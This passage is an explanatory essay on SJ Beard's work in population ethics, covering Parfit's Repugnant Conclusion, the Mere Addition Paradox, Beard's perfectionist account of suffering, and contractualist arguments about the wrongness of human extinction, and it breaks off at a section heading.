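# SJ Beard on population ethics and the value of future people

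## The problems about future people that Beard took up

SJ Beard is a philosopher at the University of Cambridge whose early work is in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its questions include how many people there should be and how bad it would be if humanity died out. Most of its central problems come from Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who worked on them for more than forty years until his death in 2017. Beard's papers are largely replies to Parfit or interpretations of his work.

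Beard wrote a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Persons and value* (2015), then joined a project on population ethics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. From there they moved to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. (Beard uses the pronoun "they", and published the earlier papers as Simon Beard.) As CSER's profile shows, their work has since spread to environmental breakdown and to methods for studying unprecedented events. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the papers that matter here. Beard wrote the first two alone and the other four with Patrick Kaczmarek, a colleague at the Cambridge centre:

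- *What Is Unfair about Unequal Brute Luck?* (2019), on children born to badly off parents
- *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), on whether one of Parfit's own remedies works
- *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), on the claims of people who might never exist
- *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), on what earlier generations' sacrifices ask of us
- *On Theory X and What Matters Most* (2022), on the theory of population that Parfit was looking for
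- *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024), on whether well-being should count for less because it comes later

### Quality against numbers

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) starts with a country whose population could grow at either of two rates. Faster growth would in time produce twice as many people, all of them worse off, with poorer housing, crowded schools and less unspoilt countryside. Their lives would still be well worth living. This outcome is worse if all that matters is how well lives go on average, but anyone who thinks each extra good life adds value has to weigh the loss in quality against the gain in numbers.

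To make that weighing exact, philosophers give each life a welfare level, which measures how good the life is overall for the person living it. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for that person, and a life barely worth living is just above zero. Such a life might contain great joys that barely outweigh great pains, or very little of anything. Parfit asked readers to imagine the second kind, in which people never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is piped background music).

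A population of 10 billion people at welfare level 100 has a total welfare of 1 trillion units, while 1.1 trillion people at level 1 have a total of 1.1 trillion. If more total welfare is always better, the second population is better. More generally, when N people live at level h, any population of more than N × h ÷ e people at level e has a larger total, however small the positive level e is. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the result that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

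Parfit thought that a moral view with this implication could not be defended by pointing out that no planet could hold such a population. If a view implied that the painless destruction of all life would be the best outcome, its defender could not save it by saying that nobody is able to bring this about, since on that view we ought to regret being unable to. He also compared the vast population with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much happiness out of resources that utilitarians would have to feed everyone to it. Nobody can imagine the monster's life, which would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, but it is easy to imagine a drab life and then a great many of them.

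Even without measuring value by the sum of welfare, two weaker assumptions lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. The first is what Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, called the Simple View, the view that every life worth living makes the world better and that this value does not shrink as the number of such lives grows. The second is that the value of all lives fits on one scale, so that a number could represent what each life contributes. Suppose an excellent life contributes a million times as much as a life barely worth living. Ten billion excellent lives then contribute as much as 10,000 trillion lives barely worth living, and adding one more of the latter makes their total contribution greater. For any finite ratio, some number of lives barely worth living will contribute more than the excellent ones. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit therefore held that anyone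 who keeps the Simple View can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by denying the single scale.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit also found an argument that reaches a similar result through comparisons that each look harmless. He gave several versions. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) presents a short numerical version with three populations.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
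|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at level 101, plus 99 million others at level 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at level 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A. The original million are slightly happier and the newcomers have lives barely worth living, so nobody in either population has a selfish reason to prefer A. Z also seems better than A+, since it contains the same people with higher total and average welfare and no inequality. But if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which means that a population of a hundred million people with lives barely worth living is better than one of a million people with excellent lives.

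In Parfit's original version, the first group gains nothing and the second group is merely added, hence the name. For A+, he imagined a century before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with one population in Europe, Asia and Africa and a worse-off one in the Americas, neither aware of the other. In A, the Americas are empty. Parfit asked only whether A+ is worse than A, not whether it is better, and he doubted that most people could honestly say it would have been better if the second group had never lived. To anyone who claims to have no view on such comparisons, he offered a variant in which the extra people live in torment. Everyone agrees that this is worse than A, so everyone can compare a world with and without some of its people.

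Parfit's third population, B, has as many people as A+, all equally well off. In moving from A+ to B, the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses. Parfit thought most people believe that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. These three beliefs cannot all be true. Rejecting the last allows the same steps to be repeated from B down to Z.

Parfit had suggested that A+ might be neither worse than A nor as good as A, in which case the argument would fail at its first step. Huemer avoids this problem by giving the original million an extra unit of welfare, so that the first step leads to a better outcome rather than one that is merely not worse.

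### Which people exist

The Non-Identity Problem can arise even when the number of people stays fixed. Parfit (2017) illustrates it in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* with the case of a woman named Clare. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that does no harm until it kills them at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait.

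If Clare doesn't wait two months to conceive, it is hard to say who could complain. Had she already been pregnant and refused a treatment that would give her child another forty years, that child clearly could. But a child conceived two months later would be a different child. The child with the short life has a life well worth living, and would never have existed if Clare had waited. So if one outcome can be worse than another only when it is worse for somebody, Clare does not make things worse by not waiting.

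The same difficulty applies to whole societies. Parfit describes a community that picks a cheap energy policy which worsens global warming and, over several centuries, leads to floods and droughts that kill many people. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough time the people it kills would not otherwise have lived. Parfit believed that the policy is as wrong as it would be if the same people would have lived either way. He conceded that many philosophers disagree. Some think we have a weaker reason than usual to avoid such effects. David Boonin accepts that these outcomes are worse, but argues that an act which is worse for no one cannot be wrong, even in a case like Clare's.

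For much of his life, Parfit thought the solution was to judge outcomes without asking whom they were better or worse for. That works well when each outcome has the same number of people, since we can prefer the one with better lives. When the numbers differ, the obvious extension is to compare total wellbeing, which leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* presents the two problems as connected in this way.

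Beard has also written about people who are certain to exist but whose start in life depends on what their parents did. In CRASSH's *What is unfair about unequal brute luck?*, an interview for a humanities research centre at Cambridge, they recall that the idea for the paper came to them quickly in a doctoral seminar and that several journals rejected the paper as too insubstantial. The paper criticises luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through "brute luck", meaning through no choice or fault of their own.

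In Beard's example, two couples start out equal, but one is thrifty and hard-working and the other is neither. Luck egalitarians accept the resulting inequality. Then each couple has a child, and the poorer child has done nothing to deserve a worse start. Moving money between the parents would help, but it would also compensate the poorer couple for their idleness. Waiting to compensate the child in adulthood may cost more and undo less of the disadvantage. Beard favours the view that the unequal luck is itself unfair, whatever distribution of goods it produces. An inequality that was fair between two couples can therefore become unfair once they have children, and society then has reason to redistribute between the parents while the children grow up.

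### Accepting, despairing or denying a premise

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, counts J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg among them. Huemer goes further and calls it "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics". He finds each step from A to Z more certain than the feeling that Z is worse, which he distrusts. When we compare A and Z, we may be picturing ourselves in each and choosing the nicer life, which ignores how many other people get to live in Z. We are also bad at grasping very large numbers, so a billion lives feel much like a million.

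In reply to the point about numbers, Parfit wrote that those who reject the conclusion understand perfectly well the belief that no number of poor lives would be enough, whether or not they can picture the number. This shows that the belief makes sense, but it does not rebut Huemer's charge that the belief is unreliable.

One could also accept each comparison but deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned this principle. Huemer replies with a standard argument that people whose preferences violate it can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money.

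Arrhenius drew a bleaker lesson. He proved that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions, each of which looks hard to give up. In plain words they are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. A slight gain for one person does not outweigh a fall from excellent lives to very poor ones for some large enough number of others.
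3. Lowering one person slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
4. There is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
5. There is some number of excellent lives whose addition is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The fifth condition is the one that challenges people like Huemer, who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Earlier proofs had required a theory to avoid that conclusion, so anyone who accepted it could reject the requirement. Arrhenius instead required a theory to avoid what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. An example compares the same 10 billion people at level 100 with a population of a billion people in agony at level −100 and 1.2 trillion people at level 1. The second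 population has the higher total welfare, 1.1 trillion against 1 trillion, so a believer in total welfare must prefer it despite the agony. One can accept the ordinary version and still reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Greaves surveys the rival theories in *Population axiology* and takes such theorems to show that choosing among them means choosing which intuition to give up.

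The remaining option is to deny a premise, such as the Simple View. John Broome and others hold that a life improves the world only if it is above some critical level higher than zero. Parfit objected that lives between zero and that level must then either make no difference to the world's value or make it worse. If they make no difference, it would be no worse for people in that range to have lives barely worth living than lives that were nearly reasonably good. If they make the world worse, enough fairly decent lives would be worse than a smaller number full of suffering. Another way to reject the Simple View is to say that each extra good life adds less value than the last, so that the total never exceeds some limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. But the badness of extra lives full of suffering surely does not diminish in this way, and Parfit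 saw no plausible way to treat good lives differently.

Parfit kept the Simple View and gave up the single scale. He held that every life barely worth living adds value, but that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. Philosophers call the excellent lives lexically superior. His reasons concerned what he called the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love, and an early form of the view was called perfectionism. Lexical superiority also offers a way to resist Arrhenius's proof, which relies on a finite series of slight steps between any two welfare levels. A defender of the view can deny that such steps lead all the way from a poor life to an excellent one. Beard shares Parfit's hope of a satisfactory theory. In their thesis, Beard treats the impossibility results as a serious challenge and traces them to assumptions about welfare and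 personal identity that philosophers can reject.

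## Whether many poor lives can outweigh fewer excellent ones

The impossibility proofs describe a population by how many people it has at each welfare level. That is enough information only if nothing makes a life better or worse except by making it better or worse for the person living it. In their 2015 thesis, Beard identified this as a key assumption behind the proofs and rejected it, though they granted that it is very plausible.

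Their reason is that we can judge the parts of a life from viewpoints other than that of the whole person. Parfit had argued that being the same person over time consists of psychological connections, such as shared beliefs, intentions and character traits. These connections are much stronger within some phases of a life than across all of it. For example, a girl might spend her eighth year in agony and grow into a contented woman of seventy with few of the girl's beliefs or aims. Her life as a whole may well have been good for her, but the year was still terrible for the girl. Beard holds that strongly connected phases matter beyond their effect on the person's overall welfare level, particularly when they contain great suffering or the best things in life.

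If that is right, two lives at the same welfare level can add different amounts to the world, and welfare levels alone will often not tell us which population is better. Beard thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is an exception, because once we know that one group has excellent lives and the other has lives barely worth living, we can infer enough about what those lives contain to rank the two groups. Beard could therefore answer the impossibility proofs without saying that the value of populations is imprecise or that "better than" is not transitive. Beard worked out the inference in a later paper on Parfit's perfectionism.

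### Parfit's perfectionism

Perfectionism says that losing the best things in life is a change for the worse even if people gain a great deal of welfare overall. The case for it is easiest to see within a single life. Parfit compared one of the best lives an adult could live with a vastly longer life that has only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. He thought no length would make the second life better. He also imagined going back, one small step at a time, from humans to the earliest sentient animals. If greater numbers could make up for every slight loss of quality, then enough creatures with pleasures like a basking lizard's would be better than many people living the best possible human lives. Parfit found this as repugnant as the original conclusion.

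Perfectionism also gave Parfit an answer to an argument much like Huemer's. World A has N people at welfare level 100. World Alpha has N people at level 200 and a million times as many at level 1. World Y has the same number of people as Alpha, all at level 2. Parfit agreed that Alpha is better than A. Y seems better than Alpha, because it has almost twice the total welfare, equally shared. But he supposed that lives at level 2 would contain no art or science and no deep love or friendship, and that nobody living them would be morally good. He thought this loss made Y worse than Alpha. He left open whether someone choosing between the two should still create Y on the grounds that the same number of people would share more well-being more equally.

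Some philosophers say that losing the best things can outweigh so much welfare because those things are simply much better for us. Roger Crisp doubts that any amount of lemonade could make up for losing the enjoyment of *Pride and Prejudice*, and Thomas Hurka doubts that any number of successfully tied shoelaces could make up for losing Achilles's greatest feats. Beard finds these comparisons convincing within one life but not across many, since it is much less obvious that Achilles should keep his feats if everybody else must lose the ability to tie their shoes.

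If the best things mattered only because they are good for the people who have them, a population's total welfare would already include their value. Yet Parfit wanted to say that a population with the best things can be better than one with more welfare. Beard concludes that Parfit must have had impersonal value in mind, and suggests that "meaning" in life is the nearest existing idea. This is an interpretation, since Parfit never developed the view in detail. In private correspondence, Parfit said that the view had some plausibility but seemed to him "at times crazy".

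### Lives like Job's

Perfectionists hold that excellent lives contain the best things in life. Beard objects that poor lives can contain them too. In the Bible, Job has an exceedingly good life until God tests him with terrible suffering. If he never recovered, and the suffering continued until it cancelled almost everything good that came before, his life would be barely worth living, but he would still have enjoyed the best things in life. Enough people like this would together have enjoyed more of those things than any given population with excellent lives. A perfectionist who adds them up must then prefer the population of people like Job, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

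Hurka has suggested caring about the average amount of the best things instead of the total. He points out that many of us think an intensely good career loses something if it continues at a lower standard, and he would extend that attitude to whole lives and to human history. Having more people is no advantage when we use averages, but each Job might still have more of the best things than each person in the excellent population. Suppose every excellent life has 10 units of the best things and no suffering, while every Job has 20 units and a great deal of suffering. The Jobs then have the higher average as well as the higher total. Hurka also considers looking only at the highest amount in any one life, which is higher among the Jobs too.

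A perfectionist could insist that a life containing the best things is never barely worth living. Beard replies that this sets a minimum welfare level for such lives. More suffering would hardly lower the welfare of someone already near that minimum, so it might be better for many people like Job to suffer further than for one person to give up a few ordinary pleasures. Beard finds that unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

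Parfit discusses only drab lives, but this restriction does not help perfectionism avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which requires only that some population with lives barely worth living be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

### Giving suffering a value of its own

Beard keeps perfectionism and adds a matching claim about bad things. Suffering and frustration lower a person's welfare level, and on this view they also have impersonal disvalue. Enough of them would outweigh any amount of ordinary welfare. But enough of the best things would outweigh any amount of suffering, and vice versa.

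If a woman goes for a quiet walk knowing it will give her a mild headache, and the walk is exactly as good for her as the headache is bad, she ends up no worse off. Beard thinks the world may still be worse, because people who are suffering have a claim to relief, and leaving it unmet is a kind of injustice, though a weak one if they brought the pain on themselves. Suffering can also destroy meaning, and it is especially bad for the phase of the person that endures it, an idea from the thesis. Beard makes an exception for trivial suffering, such as a single mosquito bite in an otherwise good life.

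The view also needs the premise that anyone who has any of the best things in life must have many ordinary good things too. Beard does not count any enjoyment babies get from Mozart among the best things, because appreciating the music fully takes years of experience and activity, much of it enjoyable in itself. Friendship, science and bringing up children are similar. A life that contains any of the best things will therefore be well above zero unless something bad lowers it.

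As an illustration with invented numbers, a life might contain 20 units of good from the best things, 30 from ordinary goods and 49 units of suffering. Its welfare level is 20 + 30 − 49 = 1, so it is barely worth living. Ordinary goods do not count towards impersonal value, so the life's impersonal value in the same units is 20 − 49 = −29. The life therefore makes the world worse, and a trillion such lives would make it much worse.

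The same thing happens whenever ordinary goods exceed the welfare level. If b stands for the best things, o for ordinary goods, s for suffering and w for the welfare level, then b + o − s = w, so the impersonal balance b − s equals w − o. In a life barely worth living, w is close to zero, so even a modest amount of ordinary good makes the balance negative.

Beard's view also helps with an objection that Parfit raised against his own perfectionism, which seemed to rank preventing great suffering wholly below creating the best things. That ranking would let a small elite's enjoyment of art justify any amount of misery, but on Beard's view enough misery outweighs the art.

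The combined view blocks the Mere Addition Paradox, but which step it blocks depends on what the lives are like. If the people added in A+ have drab lives with little suffering, adding them may be an improvement. But moving from A+ to Z brings everyone down to a life barely worth living, which either removes the best things from the original group's lives or introduces a lot of suffering, so Z is no better than A+.

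Suppose that Z is better than A+. It must then have kept most of the best things, so its lives must also contain much suffering. Since Z cannot contain much more suffering than A+, the people added in A+ must have been suffering already, and adding them was no improvement on A. Beard likes that either step can be the faulty one. On perfectionism alone, the faulty step is always the move from A+ to Z, but Beard has always found the two steps equally suspect.

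### When better-off people make a worse world

Beard tests the view on populations of equal size. The first two below are a problem for the combined view, and the other two for perfectionism.

| Population | Good things in each life | Bad things in each life | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Q | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| R | 100, none of them the best things | 0 | 100 |
| S | 110, including some of the best things | 15 | 95 |

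Everyone in P is better off than anyone in Q, but the combined view allows Q to be better because it is free of suffering. This violates the first of Arrhenius's five conditions, which most people would regard as the safest. Beard answers that the condition assumes the disputed claim that a life's value is the same as its value to the person living it. They add that perfectionists already prefer S to R, although everyone in S is worse off. This second point is a good one against Parfit, but it has no force against someone like Huemer, who can reject both rankings and accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead.

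Parfit objected that giving bad things extra weight leads to what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion. On this conclusion, some larger population would be worse than one of many people with a high quality of life, even though everyone in the larger population had a much higher quality of life, because each of their lives would contain some intense suffering. Beard replies that quality of life is broader than welfare level and already accounts for the special badness of suffering. A life can have a higher welfare level and a lower quality, but if its quality really is higher, the combined view does not count it as worse. Parfit saw an early draft and endorsed this reply.

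The reply deals with the conclusion as Parfit worded it, but a similar problem arises if we describe the lives by their welfare levels. People who each have 60 units of ordinary goods, 10 units of real suffering and none of the best things would live at level 50 and be glad to be alive. Beard accepts that adding lives that are good for the people living them can make a population worse. Since enough suffering outweighs any amount of ordinary welfare, a vast population of these people would be worse than no population.

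A population of a million such people might even be worse than a smaller population in torment. If impersonal disvalue adds up, the million people contribute 10 units each, or 10 million in total, while 10,000 people with 100 units of suffering each and nothing good in their lives contribute only 1 million. This closely resembles Parfit's objection to critical levels.

Beard could reply that most decent lives include friendship or children, and that if these people had 15 units of the best things, their impersonal balance would be positive. Beard does say that readers may drop the claim that suffering outranks ordinary welfare, but it looks difficult to drop it and keep the rest. If some amount of the best things outranks all ordinary welfare, and some amount of suffering outweighs those best things, then it seems the suffering must outweigh all ordinary welfare too.

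The combined view avoids an implication of perfectionism that Beard considers worse. A life with 20 units of the best things, 30 of ordinary goods and 60 of suffering has a level of −10, so it is bad for the person living it. Perfectionism can still count it as an improvement to the world because of the best things it contains. On the combined view, its impersonal balance is −40, so creating it makes the world worse.

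A reviewer of Beard's paper found a harder case. The worse-off people in A+ have lives full of both suffering and the best things, but the best things outweigh the suffering, so adding these people improves on A. A second change shifts some of their suffering onto the better-off group, while reducing total suffering and adding a few more of the best things. If the worse-off group is large enough, everyone could end up with a life barely worth living in a population that is better than A+, and therefore better than A.

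Whether such lives are possible depends on how impersonal value compares with personal value. In the illustration above, one unit of the best things counted for as much impersonally as one unit of suffering, and the life at level 1 had a balance of −29. If the best things count three times as much, the balance becomes 60 − 49 = 11, and enough of these lives would be better than any number of excellent ones.

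Beard replies that the trade-off need not be linear, and that a life full of both suffering and the best things, with the best things outweighing the suffering, would be more than barely worth living. But a life barely worth living was supposed to be one whose welfare level is just above zero, whatever its impersonal value. Beard seems to be using impersonal value to help decide which lives count as barely worth living. Beard concedes that finding a theory of quality of life that supports all of these judgements "remains challenging".

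### Reasons to accept the conclusion

Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, starts from the same kind of life but draws nearly the opposite lesson, and credits Beard with suggesting Job as the example. Venkatesh separates two claims. The weaker one is the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, which is true if there is even one kind of life barely worth living that can, in large enough numbers, outweigh the excellent ones. The stronger one is that every kind of life barely worth living, including drab ones, can do so in large enough numbers. Venkatesh argues that perfectionism counts against the stronger claim but in favour of the weaker one.

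The most attractive candidates in Venkatesh's list are "chronically irritated" lives. The example begins with a population in which everyone has a painful illness but takes a perfect painkiller and has an excellent life. The dose is then lowered while the number of people increases. People keep the same art, friendships and achievements, but constant background pain leaves their lives only just worth living. A much larger population of this kind would have more of the best things, and perhaps better ones, since a thousand times as many people with the gifts of Shakespeare or Bach would learn from one another.

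Beard would say that the pain in these lives outweighs what is best in them. Venkatesh allows for a perfectionist who thinks that additional suffering always matters more, and calls this position "not implausible" but considers its perfectionism very modest. So the two disagree about whether pain that has already lowered a person's welfare level should count against the world a second time. Venkatesh's argument is conditional and does not depend on perfectionism being true.

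Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, goes further, holding that the conclusion is probably true. He argues that if it were repugnant in itself, it should seem repugnant however we fill in the details. His counterexample compares ten billion blissful blue whales with a far larger number of ordinary people whose joys only just outweigh their sorrows. Few of us would be certain that the world with the whales is better. Tännsjö is willing to consider giving extra weight to higher pleasures and to intense suffering, but only as a matter of degree. He notes that the two adjustments might cancel out, leaving something close to the ordinary utilitarian sum. Beard cannot accept this, because extra weight that is only a matter of degree does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

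It may not be necessary to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement in the journal *Utilitas*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) deny that a theory of population must do so to be minimally adequate. The 29 signatories are philosophers, economists and others, including Tännsjö, Greaves and Broome. They do not say that the conclusion is true, and they disagree about why it should matter less. Some distrust our intuitions about huge numbers, or think the impossibility theorems are good arguments for the conclusion. Others point out that such populations may never be possible in practice, or doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning. People who judge outcomes by how they affect particular people may also see no reason to prefer the smaller population if a life barely worth living is the best that each person in the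 larger one could have had.

When Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced the statement online, some readers complained that it relied on the signatories' standing and offered little new argument. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics. That position affects how we should assess Beard's view. Ranking Q above P is hard to accept, and much of the reason for accepting it is that it helps to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Those who agree with the signatories could still give suffering special weight, but they would need to defend that on other grounds.

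Beard also discussed the ethics of creating people in a BBC Radio 3 programme about their own decision to have two children. According to CSER, Beard asks whether having the children, whom they love, was the biggest moral mistake they ever made, and talks to academics, campaigners and ordinary parents about family life in a time of overpopulation and climate change.

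## Whether human extinction would wrong anyone

The Simple View holds that every life worth living makes the world better. If so, human extinction would be an enormous loss, because it would prevent all the good lives that could have followed. But such a loss need not wrong anyone. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) ask whether people who never come to exist could have a complaint against those who prevented their existence.

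### Why there may be no victim

The opposing case comes from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. Scanlon does not let people reject a principle by appealing to impersonal value, so they cannot object that the universe would be worse without us. Each objection must also be some individual's own, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one.

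Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. She holds that we wrong people when we fail to consider their interests, which means ignoring a burden they would have to bear. If we decide not to create a person, nobody exists to bear the burden of that decision. She also denies that existence is an interest, since people must exist before they can have interests.

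On this view, there is still plenty wrong with nuclear war, but it is much harder to say what would be wrong if everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children and the last generation lived out comfortable lives.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, is also a contractualist, but he gives up Scanlon's ban on impersonal value. He holds that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be, and that the right response to such value includes wanting humanity to survive. But he defends what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a person, even a happy one, makes the world neither better nor worse, all else equal.

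Finneron-Burns later questioned whether Frick can separate the value of humanity from the creation of people. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. The Great Sphinx is different, because we can cherish it without wanting more Sphinxes. Since humans die, anyone who wants humanity to last must want new people, though on Frick's view the reason for creating them is not that their lives would be good for them.

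### Good for a person without being better

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with what Finneron-Burns and Frick say in favour of preventing extinction. They object only to the claim that contractualists must ignore people who would never exist. Their reply relies on the Wide Person-Affecting Principle from Parfit's last paper. Under this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit people less.

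The principle counts both comparative and existential benefits. A doctor who gives a sick woman ten more good years gives her a comparative benefit, because she is better off than she would otherwise have been. Her parents gave her an existential benefit by conceiving her, because her life is good for her. She would not have been worse off if they had never conceived her, since she would not have existed to have any level of welfare. The principle explains why Clare, in the Non-Identity Problem, should wait to conceive, since the child with the longer life would receive a larger existential benefit.

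Parfit used the principle to compare outcomes and never settled what it implies about wrongness. In 2011 he wrote that we cannot appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist, but by his last paper he thought benevolence could give us reasons to create people for their own good. He promised to return to the claim that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone, but never did. Beard and Kaczmarek say they do not want to put words into his mouth, and the argument about complaints is their own.

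Beard argues that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. On this view, a person whose existence a principle would prevent can object to it in the outcome where they exist and are glad to, so nobody has to object without existing. When the same people will exist whatever we do, failing to benefit someone is much the same as burdening them. Contractualists mostly discuss such cases, so they have had little reason to ask whether the lost benefit or the burden is what matters.

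Beard and Kaczmarek argue that coming into existence can affect someone's interests. They consider a person created to live in misery, and most people would agree that this person has been wronged. The person has an interest in the kind of life they get, so a good life should matter as well as a bad one.

Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable person exists and can complain, while the happy person we fail to create does not exist. Beard and Kaczmarek would say that this assumes what she needs to prove. But they claim more than they need to when they call the failure to create someone "bad for" that person and a kind of harm. Parfit's principle is only that an outcome can be less good for people, and it is hard to see how an outcome could be bad for someone who is not in it.

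### Everyone who is never born

Almost anything we do can affect who is born. Finneron-Burns objects that if possible people could complain about not being created, and their complaints outweighed our burdens, every action would be wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek raise the same problem for philosophers who say that not existing is as bad for a person as living with a welfare level of zero. On that view, everyone who is never born suffers the same harm as someone whose welfare we have reduced from a good level to zero. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by treating claims to existential and comparative benefits as different in kind, so a smaller comparative benefit might take priority over even a huge existential one.

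Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possible child's life would be worth 100 units to the child, and that raising the child would leave an unwilling parent 10 units worse off. If existential benefits (the benefits of coming into existence) count as much as other benefits, the child's claim outweighs the parent's. If they count for a twentieth as much, the child's claim is worth only 5 units and the parent may refuse. But that claim would still outweigh a living person's objection to a safety measure that prevents extinction and leaves each living person 1 unit worse off. With this weighting, nobody would have to bear an unwanted child at great personal sacrifice, but humanity would still be wrong to let itself die out to avoid a small burden.

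The result depends heavily on how much weight existential benefits get, which Beard and Kaczmarek leave open. If existing people's claims always came first, we would never have to make even the slightest sacrifice for possible people. If existential benefits counted for a fifth as much instead of a twentieth, the parent would be required to have the child. Contractualists also compare complaints one at a time, so the fact that trillions of people might live in the future does not strengthen the case against extinction.

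A lower weight also does not help when a choice affects only which people will exist. If I take the bus instead of walking, one set of people may eventually be born instead of another, and each set could complain about the choice that excludes it. Scanlon's test compares objections to a principle with objections to its alternatives, so the natural answer is that these complaints are about equally strong and neither gives a reasonable ground for rejection. Extinction is different because only one side has people who would miss out on existing. Beard and Kaczmarek do not make this argument, but they seem to need something like it.

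### Whether happy lives are neutral

Frick gives three reasons to accept the intuition of neutrality, and Beard and Kaczmarek find all of them weak. The first is that the intuition fits the common belief that we have strong moral reason not to create a miserable person but no moral reason to create a happy one just because they would be happy. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this belief partly reflects a separate belief that people should be free to decide whether to become parents.

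The second reason is that when we value safer roads, we ignore the descendants of the people we save, even though the descendants' combined well-being would be far greater than that of the people saved. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we also ignore the descendants with bad lives, which neutrality does not permit. Suppose a safety scheme leads to 1,000 extra people, of whom 990 have good lives and 10 have terrible ones. If the good lives are neutral and the bad ones count, the extra people count only against the scheme. Beard and Kaczmarek think we leave descendants out because we know so little about what their lives will be like.

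As evidence, Beard and Kaczmarek point out that when we do know, as with genetic screening meant to spare future people from disabilities, we include the effects. This is less convincing because screening often determines which child a couple will have, and they allow that someone who accepts neutrality can still think parents should have the happiest child they can.

Frick's last reason is that neutrality helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that every theory of population has some objectionable implication, and that valuing future lives does not settle how much weight they should have against other things.

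They end by conceding that none of this could force an unwilling contractualist to change their mind. They call the view that potential people have no claims on us a "legitimate position", but only one of several that contractualists can take. This conclusion is modest, but it shows that Finneron-Burns and Frick need a further argument if they want to exclude the unborn.

### What we may owe the dead

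Kaczmarek and Beard have a second argument for people who still think the unborn have no claims. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that even if humanity unanimously decided to end itself, doing so would wrong the people who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

The principle behind this is their Unfinished Business Account. It applies when someone makes a great personal sacrifice beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that this will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote the good that the sacrifice made possible, they wrong the person who made it.

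Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is about a man named Jeff, who needs a liver transplant through no fault of his own. A stranger named Michael donates part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Suppose the transplant could have given Jeff another thirty years. Michael had no duty to help, he gave up a great deal, and he could reasonably expect the gain to exceed his loss. Jeff's drinking did not shorten Michael's life any further, but it meant that Michael's sacrifice gave Jeff four months instead of thirty years. They think common sense recognises that Michael's sacrifice gave Jeff a reason not to waste it.

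If earlier generations made sacrifices so that later ones could flourish, we are in Jeff's position. This argument suits a contractualist because the people wronged would be real individuals who had reasons of their own. It also does not require that the dead become worse off after they die.

Kaczmarek and Beard limit the obligation in two ways. A benefactor cannot oblige us to accept a greater sacrifice than the one they made. And obligations to the past should decide what we do only if they are broadly in line with our long-term interests and consistent with our idea of a good life. The second limit is a problem for the case they want to explain, in which everyone has decided that humanity should end. These people may find that having children conflicts with their idea of a good life. The dead might still have a complaint against them, but it is not clear that this would make their decision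 wrong all things considered.

### Finneron-Burns's two objections

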